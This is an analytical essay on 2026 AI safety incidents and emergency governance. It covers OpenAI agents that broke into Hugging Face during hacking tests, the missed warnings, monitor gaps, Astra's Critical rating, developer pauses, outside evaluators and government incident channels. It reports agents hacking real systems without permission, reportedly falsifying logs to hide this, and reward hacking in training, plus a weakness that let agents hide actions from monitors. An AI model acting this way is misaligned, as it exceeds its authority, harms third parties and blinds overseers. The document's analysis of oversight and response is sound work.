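There had been warnings for about seven weeks. The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details of OpenAI's technical report that Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

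| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet and leaving messages without permission | The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an internal service to fail | Staff opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing |
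| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI had not yet connected the break-in with its own tests |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day connected them with Hugging Face |

Staff treated the failure on 5 July as something to repair, much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated a near miss as a success. The alert of 27 June is more troubling, because it came two weeks before the break-in and reached people who could have stopped the test. Apparently no rule required them to, just as no rule required bank supervisors to act when they put a bank on a watch list. OpenAI has since said it is adding clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

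OpenAI said in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it used the slightly stronger "should have".

OpenAI also found that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous plans, were not running on these tests. It believes that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but investigators improved the monitoring during the review with the incident in mind, so hindsight makes the estimate less reliable. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on one in June.

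OpenAI's training and testing of its models were partly at fault. During training, some agents had received rewards for completing tasks by forbidden means, which may have made such behaviour more likely. The hacking test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Giving agents a safe way to report that a task looks impossible would take little effort, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to make such reports.

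Outsiders could check only part of this account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, concentrating on the period from 7 to 13 July (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their report is useful independent evidence of what the agents did, but the history of missed warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had put its own review under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee.

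Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests going back to April, so the first incident happened at least three months before the public learned of it. Meta reported that a model had hacked real systems before release. These incidents might never have become public if Hugging Face had not announced its break-in first. In Europe, developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover a model kept for internal research.

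### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI was still investigating the breach when a separate model, Astra, reached the top level of its framework. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it announced this the next day. A model meets that level if it satisfies either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

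- It can find previously unknown flaws of every degree of severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The agents in July had come close to meeting the second condition, if Hugging Face counts as well protected, though nobody had given them the goal of attacking it. OpenAI nevertheless calls Astra the first model it has placed at this level.

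OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra a day after its finding, whereas the Federal Reserve let months pass before acting at Silicon Valley Bank. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool use. Its framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

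It is harder to decide whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. It had promised to halt development at the Critical level if its safeguards fell short, but it allowed some Astra training and testing to continue. That is consistent with the promise if the company may judge each piece of work separately. On a stricter reading, all work should have stopped until the safeguards were complete.

The safeguards were not ready in advance either. OpenAI explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had spent the weeks since the breach defining stronger security requirements and had only started to put them in place, with a significant number of tasks still to do. The framework had specified when to act and roughly what to achieve, but staff had to work out much of the detail after the alarm. They had some notice, because OpenAI had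 first treated a model as High for cyberattacks six months earlier.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with wider access to follow for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also warned users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

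OpenAI's evidence included tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are supposed to catch what the model does not refuse. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had set a numerical standard for its filters, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5 per cent is enough.

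OpenAI also gave the models nearly impossible tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions and had modelled the test on the July incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's leaders, who made the final decision, also had a large commercial interest in the outcome.

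### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused some training after the July breach, although nothing in its framework required it to. It first stopped its most advanced models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, in its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, in effect admitting that the framework had not covered the problem.

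This led to something much closer to a complete response framework, with a trigger, an action and owners. When the monitors find signs of a serious breach, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof that let the test continue in June. The drawback is the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about a fifth of that used by the activity being monitored.

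OpenAI aims to send the alert within half an hour of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the work. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours. Stopping the work within an hour would have prevented most of it, but an hour may be too long with faster models. OpenAI has since built a control room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety practices. Deciding to give the order is now probably the slowest step.

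On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and described a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Four days later, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It responded far more quickly than it had in the summer, but a single case cannot show that the new rules will always work.

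Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack the improved defences and fixed the flaws they found. It also cut its training systems off from the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, which the 30-minute rule depends on. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

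OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. The company later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This decision is some of the best evidence in this section that OpenAI would give up revenue for safety. It is unclear whether the company's written framework required the decision, because OpenAI has not published a threshold for how often a model may exceed its instructions.

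### The pledges to admit outside evaluators

By September, several researchers were arguing that occasional outside tests were not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, so it stood to gain, but its argument is sound. The model mainly responsible for the breach was not going to be released, so a pre-release test would never have covered it.

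On 12 September Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have carried out their pledges differently. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

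| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff from METR, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Office space, company computers, and tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data, records and researchers, agreed for each project |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Set questions, such as whether a model could secretly work against its developers |
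| Publication | METR needs no prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, for anything learned from staff |

Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short pilots. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's has six weeks. METR's first project covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest. None of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which would have been the most useful check in June. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House accord, so broader access may follow.

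Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the agreements a retreat. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the July breach, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. They may be bitter about losing their jobs, and outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even so, remaining staff may now hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator. Bénabou's argument for protecting dissenters in advance applies to them too.

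Anthropic's arrangement is better in principle because evaluators can investigate incidents and practices that the company did not select. It also requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it. But METR is a small organisation that now works inside both companies, and no law requires Anthropic to grant access, so it can end that access at any time.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

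On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. He added that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay.

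Anthropic had argued in February that it made little sense for one company to stop alone, and nine months later it briefly stopped alone. The two positions are compatible, because a short delay sets a company back much less than an open-ended pause. If AI capability doubles every four months, a competitor that continued at full speed for six weeks would improve its AI by about 27 per cent. That is a significant loss of ground when the leading companies are a few months apart, but Anthropic could recover from it.

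According to Mathur, the company also moved more than 100 additional staff to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The second figure shows that the search was thorough, but also how many weaknesses existed while the company was training and running its earlier models. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. This will give staff a little time to find any serious fault in the model before it can affect the next generation.

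Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, which may account for some of this. Its policy calls for ambitious security projects at that level, but not for a delay in training. Anthropic chose to go beyond its written commitments by delaying training, and it could choose differently next time.

### Required and improvised actions

The table separates the actions that followed from a published framework from those that a company decided on at the time.

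| Action | Did a framework require it? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Tests that could not rule out the danger |
| OpenAI's High safeguards for biology and cyberattacks | Yes | Tests and caution |
| OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026 | No | The Hugging Face breach |
| Restrictions on developing and releasing Astra | Yes, though not in detail | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level |
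| OpenAI's 11-day pause | No | A second escape |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Internal tests |
| Embedded evaluators | No | A public pledge after the summer's incidents |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | A decision to raise its standards |

As intended, the frameworks led developers to act before any known harm, but mostly when acting required little sacrifice. Astra is the main exception, though it is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already responded to the breach by pausing training and starting to rebuild its security when it found that Astra might be Critical. Nobody can say whether OpenAI would have slowed Astra as much without the breach, or whether it would have released the model sooner without a framework.

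There are also few cases, nearly all from two companies. A developer that has reported no incidents may have better controls, or it may not have looked for them. By 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. No court has ruled on those claims. Whatever their merits, the lawsuit may discourage other developers from publishing their failures, and independent evaluators may soon be a more dependable source than voluntary disclosure.

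The improvised measures would last longer if OpenAI wrote them into its framework, which it promised in August to revise. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. In November it described its new practices in more detail, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It said only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which is looser than the existing framework, where the group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by the beginning of December 2026.

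## Government plans and exercises for an AI emergency

OpenAI itself stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so no government had to take charge. A government would have to step in if a developer could not stop its own system, did not realise what the system was doing, or refused to act. By late 2026 several governments had made rules to ensure they would hear about a serious AI incident, but had decided much less about how they would respond.

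### AI in risk registers and emergency plans

A national risk register is a government's list of the dangers it thinks the country should prepare for. Britain's has included AI since 2023, but as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the country. Floods, pandemics and cyberattacks are "acute" risks, which call for an emergency response. For each acute risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario that local emergency planners can work from. The 2023 entry on AI mentioned disinformation and lost competitiveness, neither of which would need an emergency response. In 2025 the government moved its chronic risks into a separate document.

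There is a case for this approach because AI may make a cyberattack or an epidemic more likely without changing much of the response. A hospital whose computers have failed needs paper records whether a person or an AI agent attacked it. Existing plans are not enough when somebody has to act on the AI system itself, for example by ordering a developer to shut down a model or asking cloud companies to look for copies of it.

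British ministers could perhaps respond to an AI emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations lasting up to 30 days when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. They did not use these powers even for Covid-19. Unless officials have drafted regulations beforehand, they would have to write them during the emergency.

China's government mentioned AI safety when it revised its national emergency plan in February 2025. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held an exercise in June 2024 in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a security incident involving an AI system. It then published a guide to sharing information about such incidents, which companies follow voluntarily. Both mainly concerned attacks on AI systems rather than attacks by AI agents, as happened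 in July 2026.

### What happens when a report arrives

California, New York and the European Union have all made rules on reporting serious incidents.

| | Who receives the report | The developer's deadline | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Review the reports and produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027 |
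| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Report once a year |
| The EU's code of practice | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing by a fixed date, though it can demand information and restrict a model's sale |

All three sets of rules set deadlines for developers, but none for officials to respond. California's emergency office, for instance, is allowed but not required to pass a report to the federal government. American bank supervisors had similar discretion when they put a bank on a watch list.

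The deadlines are also too long for an incident as fast as the Hugging Face breach. Reports that arrive so late can still help officials learn from an incident and warn other companies. Anthropic disclosed its own models' earlier break-ins only after the Hugging Face breach became public. An agency that received a report like OpenAI's could help a lot just by asking every other developer to check its records.

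California's rules might not have required a report on the Hugging Face breach. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* repeats a Reuters report that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so this clause may apply, but a company's lawyers could argue either way. Australia has since said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, and it is similarly unclear whether rules like California's would require a report on that breach. Requiring an injury makes a rule simple to apply, but it excludes near misses, from which officials could learn with the least harm.

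### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent can cross a border in seconds, and the country it enters may mistake it for a deliberate attack. The United States and China have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and wanted to discuss export controls instead. But that November the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

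The United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. They announced it in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a matching Chinese statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", and neither defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and left open what each side would have to share. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House also did not name the agencies that would run the channel.

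The channel therefore specified what to do, which was to tell the other side, but not what would trigger it, who would own it or who would staff it. Two experts suggested possible triggers to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one would be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms than Triolo's but leave less time to act.

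Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on information it has not received. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and this rule would cover some AI incidents. An American company might comply with California's law by reporting after two weeks to an office that does not have to inform the federal government.

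Such a line can be useful even when the two sides distrust each other. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. But the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

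US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and includes a promise of more cooperation. However, the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The channel is worth having because it takes few resources and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but two months after the announcement it was still mostly a commitment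 to reach agreements later.

### Degrees of losing control

Officials also have to decide how bad an incident must be before they treat it as an emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, sort losses of control over AI by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They propose three levels:

- Deviation. The event causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the level at which US agencies count an event as a national one.
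- Bounded loss of control. The damage is great, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- Strict loss of control. The harm is permanent and as severe as it could be, such as human extinction.

They derived the levels from 12 scenarios in earlier research, using economic damage as a rough measure, and say the boundaries are not exact.

The levels should help people who use "loss of control" for very different events. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal counts an AI system as out of control if it operates beyond the scope its developers intended, which would include the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A group of scientists who met in Singapore reserved the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude those agents. An emergency plan triggered by "loss of control" would therefore have started in July 2026 under the first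 definition but not the second.

The levels have a drawback as triggers, though, because people learn how hard an event is to stop only when they try to stop it. The Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation in hindsight, but nobody could have assigned it a level until OpenAI connected it with its own tests. A trigger needs to be based on something people can observe early, such as agents running on computers that their developer does not control.

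Stix and colleagues offer officials a playbook that is mostly about prevention. They recommend examining where an AI system will work, what it can reach and what it may do without permission. If an electricity company wanted AI to schedule its repairs, for example, officials would class this as a high-stakes use and ask whether a mistake could spread from the grid to hospitals and telephone networks. They would then ask whether the system needs a connection to the grid's controls. If it does, they would limit it to the least authority the job requires, perhaps letting it recommend switching off a substation but not switch it off itself. Officials should also allow for the possibility that a future system will persuade its users to give it more access.

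All this can begin before anyone agrees on how dangerous AI is, which is an advantage. The playbook also calls for emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. Such plans matter mainly for bounded losses of control, because a deviation hardly needs a plan and a strict loss of control would leave nobody to carry one out.

Stix and colleagues think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They expect businesses and governments to give AI more access to important systems, and think even a well-intentioned AI might malfunction. They do not give a probability or a timeframe, so the claim does little to help officials decide how much to spend this year.

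### Could a crisis make cooperation possible?

Governments might accept stricter plans only after something has gone badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States and China put national advantage first, that international bodies cannot enforce rules, and that companies know far more than their regulators. They say a crisis could briefly make doing nothing worse than cooperating. They do not hope for one, and call their approach second-best, but they want governments to have good proposals ready if it comes.

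The paper compares three earlier crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments agreed on tougher bank rules quite quickly. All the major economies had suffered at once, people understood how the trouble had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, which the paper gives as one reason to prepare early.

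The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was smaller. The attackers used malicious software to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, and demanded payment to unlock them. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher working on his own stopped the spread by registering an internet address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, with the new National Cyber Security Centre in a leading role, but little changed internationally because no institution had responsibility for the problem.

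The paper's example of failure is Covid-19. Countries blamed one another, competed for vaccines and disagreed about the origin of the virus, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. This judgement is a little harsh, given the new international health rules and the pandemic agreement, although the agreement is unfinished.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers, technical experts have authority in the field, and institutions for coordinating a response already exist. The list is sensible, but three cases are too few to test four conditions, especially when the researchers knew how each case had ended. An AI crisis might well not meet the first two conditions. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals, only China would be harmed, and it might doubt that the damage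 was an accident.

The 1986 Chernobyl accident, which the paper mentions more briefly, is perhaps its best evidence for preparing. Within five months, governments had adopted a treaty that obliges them to notify others of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. They moved that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on the subject. The treaty requires governments to report the time, place and nature of an accident, the sort of detail that the US–China channel lacked.

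The paper's recommendations follow the same idea:

- Governments should draft agreements now, with parts that they can adapt to different crises.
- AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, should have a formal role in emergencies and the money to perform it.
- Each country should give officials emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set beforehand, such as the power to demand data or restrict a system temporarily. Courts and legislatures should be able to check how officials use them.
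- Developers should build ways to shut down their systems, and agree with governments on how to share information in a crisis.
- Officials should rehearse, and should practise explaining an incident to the public without causing panic or blaming the wrong people.

The automatic powers matter most because they would link a trigger to an action and to someone responsible for taking it. They are also the easiest to abuse, so their safeguards should be settled from the start.

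Events since March 2026 partly fit the argument. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel after a powerful new model and a series of break-ins alarmed them, without waiting for a catastrophe. This suggests that a serious scare can be enough to start cooperation. But the agreement is thin, which is consistent with the Chatham House paper. Better rules adopted after the first real crisis would come too late if that crisis were irreversible.

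### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. The roughly 30 participants included intelligence and security officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) describes the workshop's five scenarios, all set in 2030, which differ in how capable AI has become, whether people can control it, and how many developers are in the lead.

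| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving but becomes easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Adopt AI widely and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, mostly under its users' control | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | A very fast and destructive war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
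| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent anyone from building them |

The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the whole range, including superintelligence within five years. Other recommendations included arms-control agreements, limits on AI in military decisions, and checks to stop one person or faction from controlling powerful systems.

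The organisers chose scenarios to bring out dangers that they thought governments were neglecting. The workshop's closing call to prepare for those dangers is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of how likely they are. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that the method is to consider what would follow if each future occurred, not which is most likely. That is useful for testing a policy. For example, international cooperation appears in three of the five rows, so a government could start building it without knowing which future to expect.

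A rehearsal can expose gaps in emergency plans that a discussion of 2030 cannot. Officials in a simulated emergency might find that two ministries each expect the other to order a shutdown, or that nobody answers a contact number. Such gaps are real even if the scenario is far-fetched. Participants in Exercise Cygnus found gaps of this kind in Britain's influenza plans. But they could not learn from the exercise whether the next pandemic would be influenza, and a rehearsal with a rogue AI system would likewise be no evidence that one is coming. A vivid rehearsal may even make such an emergency seem more likely than it is.

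### Fantasy documents

The American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some plans for such events do little to prepare anyone. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he studied plans for huge oil spills, the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and civil defence in a nuclear war, and called them "fantasy documents". Their writers had little or no relevant experience, so they compared the disaster with something familiar and assumed that what had worked there would work again. The plans did reassure the public that experts had the danger under control, which helped the organisations that made them carry on with what they were doing.

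In their plan for Prince William Sound, Alaska, for example, the oil companies promised to have equipment at a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service for repairs and took about 14 hours to arrive.

Clarke's objection is especially strong for AI. Nobody has regained control of a dangerous superintelligence, so a plan for doing so would be close to fiction. Such a plan could also do harm if a government or developer used it to justify something they would otherwise have considered too risky.

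The usual reply is that authority, contacts and reserves are useful whatever happens. Britain's experience gives this some support, since the government could use a law drafted for influenza and extra staff brought in for a no-deal Brexit against Covid-19. For AI, the equivalents would be a shutdown order that a lawyer has already drafted, engineers whom a minister can call at night, and a list of who runs the largest data centres.

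General plans can also fail if nobody has tested them. Before WannaCry, Britain's health department had a plausible plan for a cyberattack that set out who was responsible for what. The National Audit Office found that the department had never tested the plan locally, and when the attack came it was not immediately clear who should lead. Some hospitals shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough.

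Clarke's criticism is therefore stronger against plans that promise a result nobody knows how to achieve or rehearse, such as defeating a rogue superintelligence, than against plans that promise something people can test. For example, a government can telephone a developer without warning at three in the morning, ask it to stop a model, and time how long that takes.
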